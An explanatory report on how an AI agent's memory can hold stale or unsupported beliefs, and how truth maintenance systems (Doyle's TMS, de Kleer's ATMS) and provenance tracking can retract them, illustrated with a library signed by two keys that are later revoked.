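# Keeping an AI agent's beliefs up to date: truth maintenance, belief revision and provenance

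## How an agent comes to act on facts that are no longer true

An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, searching files, sending messages or publishing software, often over many steps and sessions. Developers give agents a memory so that they do not have to relearn the same facts each time. But software changes, people change jobs and companies withdraw certificates, so an agent that relies on an old note can act on facts that are no longer true.

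Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stored each belief with the reasons for it. In the 1980s logicians set out formal conditions for a rational change of belief, and database researchers later worked out how to compute the provenance of a result, a record of its sources and the steps that produced it. Those methods work on formal statements with fixed meanings, whereas an agent's memory mostly holds sentences in ordinary language that one model call wrote and another must interpret. How much of the older work carries over is an open question.

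### Weights, context and memory store

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, sorts a language model's memory by whether it sits in the model's parameters, its context window, or an external store.

When a model names the capital of Peru without looking it up, the answer comes from its parameters, usually called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed after training ends. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a release date of September 1, 2026 and a training data cutoff of June 2026, so the model was already about two months out of date when customers first used it. Correcting a single fact in the weights is hard. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of memory and rates the kind inside the model as the weakest for auditing and deletion.

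The context is the text that the model receives with a request, including instructions, the conversation so far and the output of tools. Its maximum size, the context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) and is one million tokens for each of Anthropic's current models. The context is lost when a session ends. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with a fresh context, and only written notes carry knowledge from one session to the next.

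*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an agent needs separate storage even with a context window of a million tokens. A longer window still doesn't keep information after the session ends, and it provides no way to find the relevant line in months of history or to control deletion or access.

An agent can keep a memory store, which is a collection of records outside the model. In a typical design, a model reads the transcript of a session and writes down what seems worth keeping, and the software saves each statement as a record. When a new request arrives, a search procedure ranks the records and copies the top few into the context. It may rank them by shared words, similarity of meaning, links in a graph or date. Only the copied records can affect how the model handles that request.

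An agent may load only a small share of its stored notes. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes it has written for itself, according to Anthropic. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit when an agent saves new records. In the usual arrangement, the model call that saves them sees the transcript and only a limited number of old records.

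Still, the store is the only place where an outsider can read, date, correct or delete a single fact, so most attempts to keep an agent's beliefs current focus on it.

### A library, a service and two keys

A small example from software publishing contains most of the difficulty. Library L carries two digital signatures, one made with key K1 and one with key K2. A signature shows that the holder of a key vouched for the file. The holder can revoke the key, for instance after a theft, and signatures made with it then count for nothing. L passes verification if at least one of its two keys is valid. Service S uses L and reads a configuration file, C. An agent may publish S if L passes and a security scan has found C clean. In logical notation, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

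S may go out if (K1 valid ∨ K2 valid) ∧ C clean.

The agent checks K2 on Sunday, K1 on Monday and C on Tuesday, and each check passes. The keys then fail one after the other.

| Day | Event | Does L pass? | May the agent publish S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Agent checks K2: valid | Yes, through K2 | Not yet, C unscanned |
| Monday | Agent checks K1: valid | Yes, through K1 or K2 | Not yet, C unscanned |
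| Tuesday | Agent scans C: clean | Yes, through K1 or K2 | Yes |
| Wednesday | Holder revokes K1 | Yes, through K2 | Yes |
| Thursday | Holder revokes K2 | No | No |

"K1 is valid", "K2 is valid" and "C is clean" are premises, facts that the agent took directly from a source, here the output of a checking tool. "L passes" and "the agent may publish S" are derived facts, which the agent concluded from other facts. A justification is a recorded step from existing facts to a derived one. "L passes" has two justifications, one from each key, and either is enough. "The agent may publish S" has one justification, which requires both "L passes" and "C is clean". The support of a fact is the set of premises on which it currently rests, directly or through other facts. The support of "the agent may publish S" shrinks to K2 and C on Wednesday and is no longer complete on Thursday.

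An agent can make two opposite mistakes. If it stops believing S on Wednesday, it holds back a sound release or runs unnecessary checks. If it publishes on Thursday, it ships software without a signature from a valid key. A good memory would also keep the beliefs that Thursday's news does not affect. The scan of C is still valid, so if the maintainers sign L with a new key, the agent has to check only that key.

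### Three ways for a record to mislead

Some records are false from the start. Suppose the scanner flagged C on Tuesday, but the agent misread the report and wrote "C is clean". Correcting a belief that was wrong all along, when the world has not changed, is called revision. Such records can come from a misreading, a model's invention or an attacker. In describing the memory of its coding assistant Copilot, GitHub (2026) grouped outdated, incorrect and maliciously injected memories together as its biggest concern.

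Other records are true when the agent writes them and become false later. "K1 is valid" was correct on Monday and wrong from Wednesday. Such a record is called stale, and changing a belief because the world has changed is called an update. Revisions and updates have different consequences for the agent's past actions. If the agent learns that its Monday check of K1 was a mistake, it makes a revision, and everything it has published since then based only on K1 is suspect. If it learns that the holder revoked K1 on Wednesday, it makes an update, and a release that went out on Tuesday was still right at the time.

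The hardest fault to notice is a conclusion that has lost its support without being contradicted. After Thursday the store still holds "the agent may publish S". The notice about K2 doesn't mention L or S, so a memory that looks for contradictions between new facts and old ones will find none. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark also uses revoked keys, stress that an agent can make this mistake even when every record in its store was accurate when written. The fault also occurs outside security. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) test for a simpler version, in which one figure is calculated from another, the original figure changes, and the agent keeps giving the old result.

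On Thursday the agent should retract its belief that it may publish S, without asserting the opposite about the software. Two revoked keys do not show that L is harmful, and a new signature could make it pass again. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, draw this distinction formally. Withdrawing a statement Q removes Q from the evidence and does not add "not Q". They also point out that a conclusion may survive the loss of one of its reasons if other evidence still justifies it, which is S's position on Wednesday. A retraction therefore has to spread from a premise to whatever depended on it, which the literature calls a cascade, and stop wherever enough support remains.

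Retrieval makes an outdated conclusion harder to catch. Suppose a user asks the agent on Friday to publish S. The search returns records that resemble the request, and the best match is Tuesday's favourable conclusion. The revocation of K2 may rank far below it. If the few records that reach the context are the same ones that would have reached it on Wednesday, even a very capable model cannot tell from them that anything has changed. It can still repeat the checks, but the memory was meant to make that unnecessary.

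In a March 2026 case at Amazon, an AI tool relied on an outdated source, but a person acted on its advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that four high-severity incidents had hit the company's retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices. Amazon acknowledged that in one of the incidents it reviewed, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an "outdated internal wiki". Amazon's statement does not identify the outage or describe what was on the wiki page. The company blames a user error, and its own systems for letting the error spread too far, and it rejects press reports that AI-written code caused several outages. If its account is right, the advice was a derived fact based on a stale page. A date and a source next to the advice would at least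 have given the engineer a reason to check it.

### Where from, when checked, and what wins

You can assess how a memory design handles outdated facts by asking where a fact came from, when it was last checked, and which fact the agent uses when two conflict.

GitHub Copilot's memory system instructs agents to check stored facts against the current code before using them. It has been on by default for individual paying users since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). When an agent discovers something useful about a codebase, it stores the fact with citations to the lines of code that support it. GitHub's example is a rule that a version number must match in three files, stored with the file name and line number of each. Before another agent applies the rule, its instructions tell it to reread those lines. If they support the rule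 and the rule proves useful, the agent stores it again, which refreshes its date. If they contradict it, the agent should store a corrected version. GitHub tested the scheme by planting false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent citations, and reports that the agents consistently caught and corrected them. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not.

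The scheme relies on the source code being in the same repository, where rereading three lines takes almost no effort. It works less well for keys. A record that L passes could cite the line of a build file where K2's name appears, and that line would look the same on Friday as it did on Sunday. To be useful, the provenance of a derived fact has to lead back through the intermediate conclusions to the premises that can change.

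A record's date also doesn't show how old its evidence is. The record that the agent may publish S dates from Tuesday. Until Wednesday it could rest on Monday's check of K1. Once K1 is gone, it rests on K2, which the agent last checked on Sunday, so the conclusion now depends on an older check although nobody has changed the record. Age limits are a crude substitute for tracking what a conclusion depends on. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's memories expire after 28 days, which limits how long an error can last if the memory isn't refreshed. In the example, both keys fail within five days of the first check, long before a 28-day limit would apply.

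An agent may still choose an outdated record when its search has also found the newer one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher number replaces a lower one. For example, an early statement might give Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one Thomas Kyd, which is factually wrong but counts as correct in the test. For 74 questions, the researchers supplied the newest statement and three irrelevant ones, and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one irrelevant statement with the outdated version, Qwen2.5 fell to 33 correct answers and Qwen3 to 65. In every new error the model gave the old value, although the prompt included the rule that higher numbers replace lower ones. Qwen2.5's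 accuracy on the full set of 100 questions also dropped from 45% to 32% when the retrieved evidence grew from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the newest statement was always present.

Both models are small, and the larger one did much better, so these figures are little evidence of how often a leading model would make this mistake. The test is also harsh in one respect, as the researchers point out, because the outdated answers often match common knowledge, so the models' training may also have favoured the old record. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of outdated memories, likewise found that a model can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to act on its replacement.

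Deployed agents do not always have a fixed rule for resolving contradictions either. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that if two of their written instructions contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily", and advises them to review their instruction files periodically.

Trusting the newest record works well for updates, since Wednesday's revocation of K1 should override Monday's check. It is much less safe when sources differ in reliability. Suppose that on Friday a colleague remarks in a chat that K2 should be fine again, while the key's holder still lists it as revoked. The remark is newer, but the agent should not publish S on that basis.

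## Doyle's truth maintenance system: recording the reasons for each belief

In the example of the two keys, the agent goes wrong on Thursday because its store holds the conclusion "the agent may publish S" without the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Jon Doyle, then a master's student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, designed a program that attaches a justification to each fact. When a belief changes, the program re-evaluates every belief that depends on it. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) summarised the program on one page, and a 1979 journal article gave the full account.

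*A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) addressed two practical problems with the reasoning programs of the time. They left fragments of their deductions scattered through their code and its execution, where nothing could reuse them. They also searched inefficiently. When a program hit a dead end, it usually went back to its most recent choice, even if an earlier one had caused the trouble, and repeated lengthy calculations along the way. If the program recorded the reasons for its beliefs, it could go straight to a choice that was responsible.

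### One program infers, another keeps the reasons

Doyle split the work between two programs. A problem solver contains the rules about the subject and draws the inferences. The truth maintenance system, or TMS, records each inference and labels each fact to show whether the recorded reasons still support it.

The TMS treats each fact as a node, a bare symbol whose content it cannot access. *Introduction to Truth Maintenance Systems*, a chapter of Forbus and de Kleer's textbook *Building Problem Solvers*, illustrates this with a rule that graduate students are underpaid and overworked, and a fact that Robbie is a graduate student. A TMS that holds both as nodes cannot conclude anything about Robbie's pay. The problem solver has to draw that conclusion and report to the TMS that the new node follows from the other two. The TMS can then update the new node's label when either of the others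 changes.

In *Truth Maintenance* (1990), McAllester thought this separation was Doyle's most influential idea, more than any particular mechanism. Because the TMS ignores content, engineers could attach the same module to programs for circuit design, fault diagnosis or scheduling. In principle, someone could attach it to a language model too.

### Nodes, labels and justifications

A node is IN if at least one justification currently supports it, and OUT otherwise. OUT does not mean false, so if the problem solver needs to reason about the negation of a fact, it creates a second node for the negation. When both nodes are OUT, nothing is known either way. After Thursday's retraction, "L passes" should become OUT and "L is harmful" should stay OUT.

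Doyle's standard form of reason, the support-list justification, has an in-list I, an out-list O and a consequent c:

⟨I | O → c⟩

It is valid when every node in I is IN and every node in O is OUT. One valid justification is enough to make c IN. The in-list therefore works as an "and", and several justifications for the same node work as an "or". The running example needs three, all with empty out-lists:

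- J1: ⟨K1 valid | – → L passes⟩
- J2: ⟨K2 valid | – → L passes⟩
- J3: ⟨L passes, C clean | – → the agent may publish S⟩

Forbus and de Kleer use "premise" only for facts that hold permanently, and "assumption" for facts that the problem solver can switch on and off. They would call "K1 valid" an assumption. This report still calls it a premise, even though the problem solver can withdraw it.

Doyle described his procedure informally. Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, restated precisely the conditions the labels must satisfy. Let M be the set of nodes that are IN. M must be *closed*, meaning that it contains the consequent of every valid justification. It must also be *founded*, meaning that its nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. A labelling that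 meets both conditions is admissible. The second condition rules out circular support, in which two facts support each other and nothing else supports either. The literature calls non-circular support well-founded.

The system is based on the view that a rational agent holds a belief only if it has a reason for it. Doyle (1992) contrasted this view with rival "coherence" theories in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*.

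### Withdrawing a premise

A node may have several valid justifications, but a typical TMS marks only one of them as its supporting justification, the one that currently keeps it IN. When the problem solver withdraws a premise, Forbus and de Kleer's version relabels the network in two steps:

1. It labels the premise OUT, then every node whose supporting justification uses the premise, then every node whose supporting justification uses one of those, until it finds no more.
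2. When the first step is complete, it goes through the nodes that it has just labelled OUT and looks for another valid justification for each. A node that has one goes back IN, and so may nodes that rest on it.

The table applies this to the week of the two keys.

| Day | Event | K1 valid | K2 valid | L passes | The agent may publish S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Agent checks K2 | OUT | IN | IN, through J2 | OUT |
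| Monday | Agent checks K1 | IN | IN | IN, through J2 | OUT |
| Tuesday | Agent scans C | IN | IN | IN, through J2 | IN, through J3 |
| Wednesday | Holder revokes K1 | OUT | IN | IN, through J2 | IN, through J3 |
| Thursday | Holder revokes K2 | OUT | OUT | OUT | OUT |

On Monday the TMS stores J1 but keeps J2 as the supporting justification for "L passes", because that node is already IN. No node's supporting justification uses K1, so Wednesday's revocation changes only K1's label and the first step stops at once. On Thursday the first step labels K2, "L passes" and "the agent may publish S" OUT. The second step checks J1, which fails because K1 is OUT, and there is nothing else to check. "C clean" keeps its label throughout.

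If the holder had revoked the keys in the opposite order, Wednesday's update would have taken more work. Losing K2 would have put "L passes" and the permission to publish OUT in the first step. In the second step, the system would have found J1 valid and returned both nodes to IN before any change reached the problem solver. The order in which justifications arrive can affect the recorded support but not the final labels.

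Suppose that on Friday the maintainers sign L with a new key, K3, and the agent checks it. The problem solver sends the TMS the justification ⟨K3 valid | – → L passes⟩, and "L passes" becomes IN. Because the TMS has kept J3, "the agent may publish S" also becomes IN, and the agent doesn't have to repeat the reasoning that led from L to S.

It may seem simpler to look for a replacement reason as soon as a node loses its support. The two steps are separate because that shortcut can leave circular support behind. Suppose that the agent, having found that L passes, put L on a list of approved libraries, and that it also treats every library on the list as passing. That adds two justifications:

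- J4: ⟨L passes | – → L is on the approved list⟩
- J5: ⟨L is on the approved list | – → L passes⟩

On Thursday, a program that took the shortcut would find that "L passes" had lost K2 but that the approved list still included L, and it would leave the node IN. The two beliefs would then support each other indefinitely. The correct procedure marks both OUT before the search begins, so neither can be used to justify the other. An agent could easily create such a circle by saving a conclusion in a summary and later reading the summary as evidence for that conclusion.

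Keeping a single supporting justification for each belief means the labels take little computation to maintain, but it limits what the TMS can explain. If someone asks on Tuesday why the agent may publish S, the TMS traces back to K2 and C and leaves out K1. Finding every set of premises that would be enough to support a belief requires a different kind of label, which Johan de Kleer introduced in *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986).

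### Defaults and the out-list

The out-list allows the TMS to hold a belief because some other belief is absent. The textbook example is a bird called Tweety, which a program assumes can fly unless it has reason to think that Tweety is, say, a penguin. For the keys, the agent could record

⟨Monday's check of K1 passed | K1 revoked → K1 valid⟩

The in-list holds a fact about Monday that later events do not change, and the out-list holds "K1 revoked", which would stop that fact from supporting "K1 valid". When the agent reads the revocation notice on Wednesday, the problem solver puts "K1 revoked" IN, the justification becomes invalid, and relabelling proceeds as before. If the agent later finds that it misread the notice and the holder had revoked a different key, "K1 revoked" goes OUT and "K1 valid" comes back IN without a new check.

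The same device can also cancel an inference. Beck notes that Doyle provided no explicit way to remove a justification once the TMS had it. A programmer can instead give every justification an extra out-list entry meaning "removed" and put that entry IN to cancel the justification. Reinstating the inference then requires a new copy of the justification with its own "removed" entry, so the network keeps growing. Beck adds a removal procedure that avoids this growth and stops early if the removed justification was not the one currently supporting the belief.

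### Contradictions and backtracking

The problem solver can mark a node as a contradiction, meaning it must never be IN. When one does come IN, Doyle's system uses *dependency-directed backtracking* to find a belief to give up. It follows the recorded justifications back from the contradiction to the defaults it depends on.

Suppose the agent is installing S and makes three default choices in this order: server A, port 8080 and logs in JSON format. It records the port choice as ⟨– | another port needed → port 8080⟩, and the other two similarly. It then finds that another program on server A already occupies port 8080. The problem solver reports a contradiction whose in-list contains "server A", "port 8080" and "port 8080 on A occupied".

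A program that backtracked chronologically would first undo its latest choice, the log format, and discard any work that depended on it. Doyle's system instead traces the contradiction to the choices of server and port. It records that these two choices conflict, and justifies that record by the fact that the port is occupied. It then picks one of them to retract, say the port, and uses the record to justify "another port needed". That node goes IN, and "port 8080" and the contradiction go OUT. The log format is unaffected. The record also stops the program from trying the same combination again. If the other program releases the port, the record loses its support and port 8080 returns as the default.

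The system chooses the port over the server by a heuristic based on the structure of the arguments that led to the contradiction. Beck points out that the justifications added during backtracking can also produce labellings that the original justifications would not have allowed.

The system also does not detect contradictions by itself. If the nodes for "K2 valid" and "K2 not valid" are both IN, the TMS leaves them both IN until the problem solver declares the pair contradictory. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, wrote that the system did not maintain consistency of beliefs "in any important sense". It guaranteed only that the beliefs were acceptable given the recorded justifications. By then he preferred the name "reason maintenance", which he called less deceptive.

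### Networks with two answers or none

Without out-lists, a network always has exactly one correct labelling, and simple forward propagation finds it. Out-lists remove that guarantee.

If one rule places S on server A unless it runs on B, and another places it on B unless it runs on A, then one admissible labelling has A IN and B OUT, and another has A OUT and B IN. The justifications favour neither. Doyle wanted the system to move to whichever labelling differed least from the previous one, but his program could only approximate that.

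Other networks have no admissible labelling at all. Suppose one rule puts S on server A unless A is overloaded, and another concludes that A is overloaded whenever S runs there:

- ⟨– | A overloaded → S on A⟩
- ⟨S on A | – → A overloaded⟩

If "S on A" is IN, the second rule makes A overloaded and defeats the first. If "S on A" is OUT, A is not overloaded and the first rule makes "S on A" IN again. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm runs forever on a loop of this form. In the smallest case, a node whose only justification is its own being OUT, the algorithm stops but wrongly labels the node IN, with itself as support. The algorithm can also run forever on a network that has a correct labelling if it keeps choosing nodes in an unlucky order, though Beck finds that shuffling the order at random fixes this in practice.

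In 1983 Doyle knew that checking a proposed labelling takes at most cubic time in the size of the network. He did not know whether a program could always construct one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. As Beck recounts, Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that deciding whether a network has any admissible labelling is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem stays NP-complete even when the program starts from a correct labelling and adds only one justification.

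How much this matters depends on how an agent uses out-lists. Ben-Eliyahu's *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models* (1996) studies the equivalent problem for logical rules. If no cycle of justifications passes through an out-list, the network has exactly one labelling, and a program can find it in linear time. If k different nodes appear in out-lists, there are at most 2ᵏ labellings, so a network with few such nodes has few labellings. The keys are an easy case because "K1 revoked" comes from outside and depends on nothing else in the network, so no cycle can pass through it. An agent that used out-lists only for outside news like this would avoid the hard cases.

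Many later systems dropped out-lists. Forbus and de Kleer found them "surprisingly hard to use" and left them out of the systems they built. Their problem solver instead enables its defaults as assumptions, withdraws some when a contradiction appears, and then tries to restore each one it withdrew.

McAllester's logic-based variant labels each statement true, false or unknown and accepts general logical constraints, so it can represent negation directly and use a rule in both directions. Given the constraint that the rotor is turning if the spark plug is sparking, it can also conclude from a stationary rotor that the plug is not sparking. McAllester reports that propagation takes time proportional to the total size of the constraints, provided that each is an "or" of statements and negated statements. However, propagation misses some conclusions because it looks at one constraint at a time.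 For example, "if P then Q" and "if not P then Q" together imply Q, but neither does alone, so propagation does not conclude Q from them.

### What an agent would have to supply

Doyle's design is appealing for an agent's memory because it handles conclusions that have lost their support without being contradicted. It also traces a belief back to its sources through any number of intermediate steps. It has no comparable mechanism for dates. A problem solver can attach a note to a justification that records how and when it made the inference, but the relabelling procedure does not use the note.

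The TMS also never observes the world. If the holder revokes K2 on Thursday and nobody tells the problem solver, S stays IN, correctly derived from a premise that is no longer true. The out-list version has the same weakness, since it treats the key as valid unless a revocation has been reported. Something outside the TMS has to decide when to check a premise again. When the colleague's chat remark about K2 contradicts the holder's list, the TMS can show what rests on each statement, but the problem solver has to choose between the two statements.

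The overhead of such a system is less of an obstacle than it was. Forbus and de Kleer warn that a TMS is worth using only when looking up a stored inference is faster than making it again, and that it slows down programs whose inferences are very quick. An agent's inferences usually involve a call to a large model or a long-running tool. Repeating a key check may take a second, but repeating the scan of C, or the reasoning that combined a dozen findings, can take much longer.

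A TMS is hard to use with a language model mainly because it needs every justification in explicit form. In 1979 a programmer had written the problem solver's rules, so the program could report which facts each rule had used. When a language model writes a sentence such as "S is ready to go out", the facts behind it may be scattered through a long transcript or missing from it. The TMS will also treat "K2 is valid" and "the backup key checks out" as separate nodes, with separate labels, unless something recognises that they state the same fact.

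Recent designs use a language model to supply the justifications that the programmer's rules once supplied, with partial success. Wang and colleagues have a model extract justifications from the dialogue, but the model sees only part of the store. *PACMI* (2026), a design for spreading retractions through an agent's memory, takes its dependency edges, the stored links from a derived fact to what it rests on, from the benchmark's annotations and leaves finding them in raw text to future work. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns memory shared by several agents, describes a two-stage search. One model call proposes many pairs of records in which the later might undermine the earlier, and a second checks each pair against the original observations and their order in time. For example, a later conversation about train travel should not change an existing itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination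 can invalidate a recommendation made for the old one. Both stages rely on the model's judgment, so the method is not guaranteed to find every hidden dependency.

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Doyle's division of labour. A language model classifies each utterance in a conversation as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, supporting or revising, and identifies the claims involved. A conventional program then updates a record of which claims depend on which others. After 2,000 turns, the program can list everything that depends on a withdrawn claim in under a microsecond, without calling a model.

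The researchers tested the method on a benchmark that streams numbered facts and later replaces 35–40% of them. Five models, the strongest of them GPT-4o, answered 46–95% of the simpler questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 94–98% with the map. In those runs the program received the changes in the benchmark's structured form, but the method still beat retrieval when GPT-4o had to extract every change from raw text. The result is encouraging for dividing the work between a model that reads the text and a program that keeps track of the facts. It is weaker evidence about cascades, because a question that asks only for the current value of a replaced fact doesn't test whether a conclusion drawn from the old value was also removed.

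The map of He and colleagues also doesn't search for another reason to keep a belief, as Doyle's system does. It flags every claim with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. If the map listed both keys under a single "L passes", Wednesday's revocation of K1 would flag the permission to publish S, even though K2 still justified it. A model reading the flag could in principle notice the remaining reason, and Park and colleagues test this ability directly.

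Some mistakes in the recorded reasons do more harm than others. If the model wrongly adds a fact to the in-list of J3, such as a licence check irrelevant to the release, the agent may hold back S or repeat a check when that fact changes. If the model leaves "L passes" out of J3, the permission to publish S will still be IN on Friday even if both revocations reach the TMS on time.

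## De Kleer's assumption-based system: holding several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system labels each fact IN or OUT for one set of beliefs at a time. On Tuesday it can confirm that the agent may publish S. To learn whether S could still go out without K1, the problem solver has to withdraw K1, let the system relabel the network and then restore K1. Johan de Kleer, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, ran into this limit in programs that look for faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works and uses that assumption to predict how the circuit should behave. If the measurements don't match the prediction, at least one component is faulty, and the program has to compare several incompatible explanations to decide what to measure next.

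*An Assumption-Based TMS* explains why Doyle's original program suited this work badly. When assumptions A and B conflicted, the program gave up one of them, even though conclusions that rested on only one of them were still useful. The only direct way to switch assumptions was to introduce a contradiction, which nobody could remove afterwards, and the program could not go back to an earlier state. De Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, or ATMS, keeps Doyle's division of labour, but instead of marking each fact IN or OUT, it lists the sets of assumptions under which the fact holds.

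### Assumptions, environments and labels

An *assumption* is a decision to take something as true, which the problem solver may later give up. The three checks in the running example supply three assumptions, written K1, K2 and C.

An *environment* is a set of assumptions, such as {K2, C}. A fact holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. A *nogood* is an environment that leads to a contradiction. A *context* is a consistent environment together with everything that follows from it, so the context of {K2, C} also contains "L passes" and "the agent may publish S".

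With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, far too many to store a context for each. De Kleer attached a *label* to each fact instead, listing only the smallest environments in which it holds. This is enough because adding assumptions never cancels a conclusion, unless the larger set is contradictory. On Tuesday "L passes" has the label {{K1}, {K2}}, and S, short here for "the agent may publish S", has the label {{K1, C}, {K2, C}}. Read as logic, the label of S is

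(K1 ∧ C) ∨ (K2 ∧ C) → S,

which is the release rule with the brackets multiplied out. Database researchers later arrived at formulas of the same form for the provenance of a query result.

To check whether a fact holds in an environment, the system looks for a subset of that environment in the fact's label. S holds in {K1, K2, C}, which contains {K2, C}, but not in {K1, K2}.

The ATMS guarantees four properties of every label:

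- *Consistent*: no environment in the label is a nogood. If the agent knows that K1 is revoked, {K1, C} may not stay in the label of S.
- *Sound*: the fact follows from every environment in the label. If {K1} appeared by itself in the label of S, the agent could publish without a scan.
- *Complete*: every consistent environment in which the fact holds contains at least one environment from the label. If the label of S listed only {K1, C}, the agent would wrongly hold back the release on Wednesday.
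- *Minimal*: no environment in the label contains another. Listing {K1, K2, C} would be redundant and would suggest that S needs both keys.

An empty label, { }, means that the fact holds in no consistent environment known so far. Like OUT, it doesn't mean that the fact is false. A fact that holds whatever the agent assumes has the label {{ }}, which contains only the empty environment.

### Updating a label

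When the problem solver reports a new justification, the ATMS updates the label of the fact that it supports. Forbus and de Kleer (1993), in *Building Problem Solvers*, give the basic procedure:

1. Take one environment from the label of each fact in the justification and merge them into one set. Do this for every possible choice, and pool the results with those from the fact's other justifications.
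2. Drop every environment that contains another one in the list.
3. Drop every environment that is a nogood or contains one.
4. If the label has not changed, stop. If it has, repeat the procedure for each fact that has a justification using this one. If the fact is a contradiction, record its environments as nogoods and delete them, and every environment that contains them, from all labels.

Their example has four assumptions, numbered 1 to 4 here. Assumptions 3 and 4 cannot both hold. Fact e has the label {{1, 2}, {3}}, fact f has {{1}, {4}}, and g follows from e and f together. Step 1 produces {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3} and {3, 4}. Step 2 drops {1, 2, 4} because it contains {1, 2}, and step 3 drops the nogood {3, 4}. The label of g is therefore {{1, 2}, {1, 3}}.

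The procedure always ends because there are finitely many assumptions. The order in which justifications arrive does not affect the final labels. Circular reasoning needs no special treatment. In the earlier circle between "L passes" and the approved list, the list entry receives the label {{K1}, {K2}} from "L passes". Passing the same two environments back adds nothing new, so the procedure stops. When both keys are gone, both labels are empty, and the two facts cannot support each other.

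### The week of the two keys, by labels

The problem solver can report each revocation as a contradiction with the assumption that the key is valid. The ATMS then records a nogood.

| Day | Event | New nogood | Label of "L passes" | Label of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Agent checks K2 | – | {{K2}} | { } |
| Monday | Agent checks K1 | – | {{K1}, {K2}} | { } |
| Tuesday | Agent scans C | – | {{K1}, {K2}} | {{K1, C}, {K2, C}} |
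| Wednesday | Holder revokes K1 | {K1} | {{K2}} | {{K2, C}} |
| Thursday | Holder revokes K2 | {K2} | { } | { } |

On Wednesday the system deletes {K1} from the label of "L passes". It also deletes {K1, C} from the label of S, because that set contains the nogood. The label of S already lists another reason to keep S, so the system doesn't have to look for one. C keeps its label {{C}} all week. If the agent checks a new key K3 on Friday, "L passes" gets the label {{K3}}, and the system uses the stored justification for S to turn this into {{K3, C}}.

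The agent can also use labels to answer questions that Doyle's single supporting justification leaves open. On Tuesday the label of S shows that the release can survive the loss of either key but not a bad scan, since C is in both environments. To find out what would happen if both keys failed, the agent can test S in {C} without changing anything in memory. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, lists such what-if analysis among the advantages of the ATMS.

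If the agent stores the date of each check with its assumption, it can also easily calculate from the label how old the evidence for S is. It finds the date of the oldest check in each environment and takes the most recent of these dates. When the agent drops K1 on Wednesday, the result moves back from Monday to Sunday, but the date on the record of S doesn't show this change.

However, a nogood is a crude way to record a revocation because it is permanent. It rules out ever assuming K1, although K1 was valid until Wednesday. By Thursday the label of S is empty, as if the release had never had any support, so an agent auditing Tuesday's decision would get the wrong answer. Undoing a nogood also takes a lot of computation. De Kleer warns that the system must then restore any narrower nogoods that the deleted one had made redundant, and that this could affect every label.

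The paper's advice is to attach an extra assumption to a justification that may need retracting, and the same device works here. If N1 stands for "Wednesday's notice is in force" and N2 for the same claim about Thursday's, the agent records the nogoods {K1, N1} and {K2, N2} instead of {K1} and {K2}. The label of S then stays {{K1, C}, {K2, C}} all week, and the agent changes only the environment in which it asks whether S holds. S holds in Tuesday's environment, {K1, K2, C}, and in Wednesday's, {K2, C, N1}. It doesn't hold in Thursday's, {C, N1, N2}, and neither key can be added back there. If the agent finds that it misread Wednesday's notice, it drops N1, restores K1 and gets S back without a new check. However, each notice requires an additional assumption, and the agent has to keep track of which environment describes the present.

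### A search with fewer repeated steps

De Kleer used a small puzzle to show why recording reasons is useful. Three variables, x, y and z, can each be 0 or 1. The program calculates a from x, b from y and c from z. Each result is the factorial of a number of 100,000 or more, which stands in for any slow computation. The program must find every combination of x, y and z for which b differs from both a and c.

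Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 slow computations, three per combination. Chronological backtracking keeps the values of earlier variables while it changes the latest one, and needs 14. Eight of those 14 are avoidable because they repeat calculations whose results the program has thrown away. For instance, the program calculates c for z = 0 while y is 0, discards it when it moves on to z = 1, and calculates it again when y becomes 1.

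If the program stores its results, it does only one computation for each value of each variable. Storing the reasons for a failure saves further work. When the program finds that b equals c for y = 0 and z = 0, it can record that pair as a nogood. The value of x played no part, so the program never needs to try the pair again with x = 1. Reiter and de Kleer (1987) traced the whole search with these records in *Foundations of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*. The search took six computations instead of 14, and the program chose a value eight times instead of 14.

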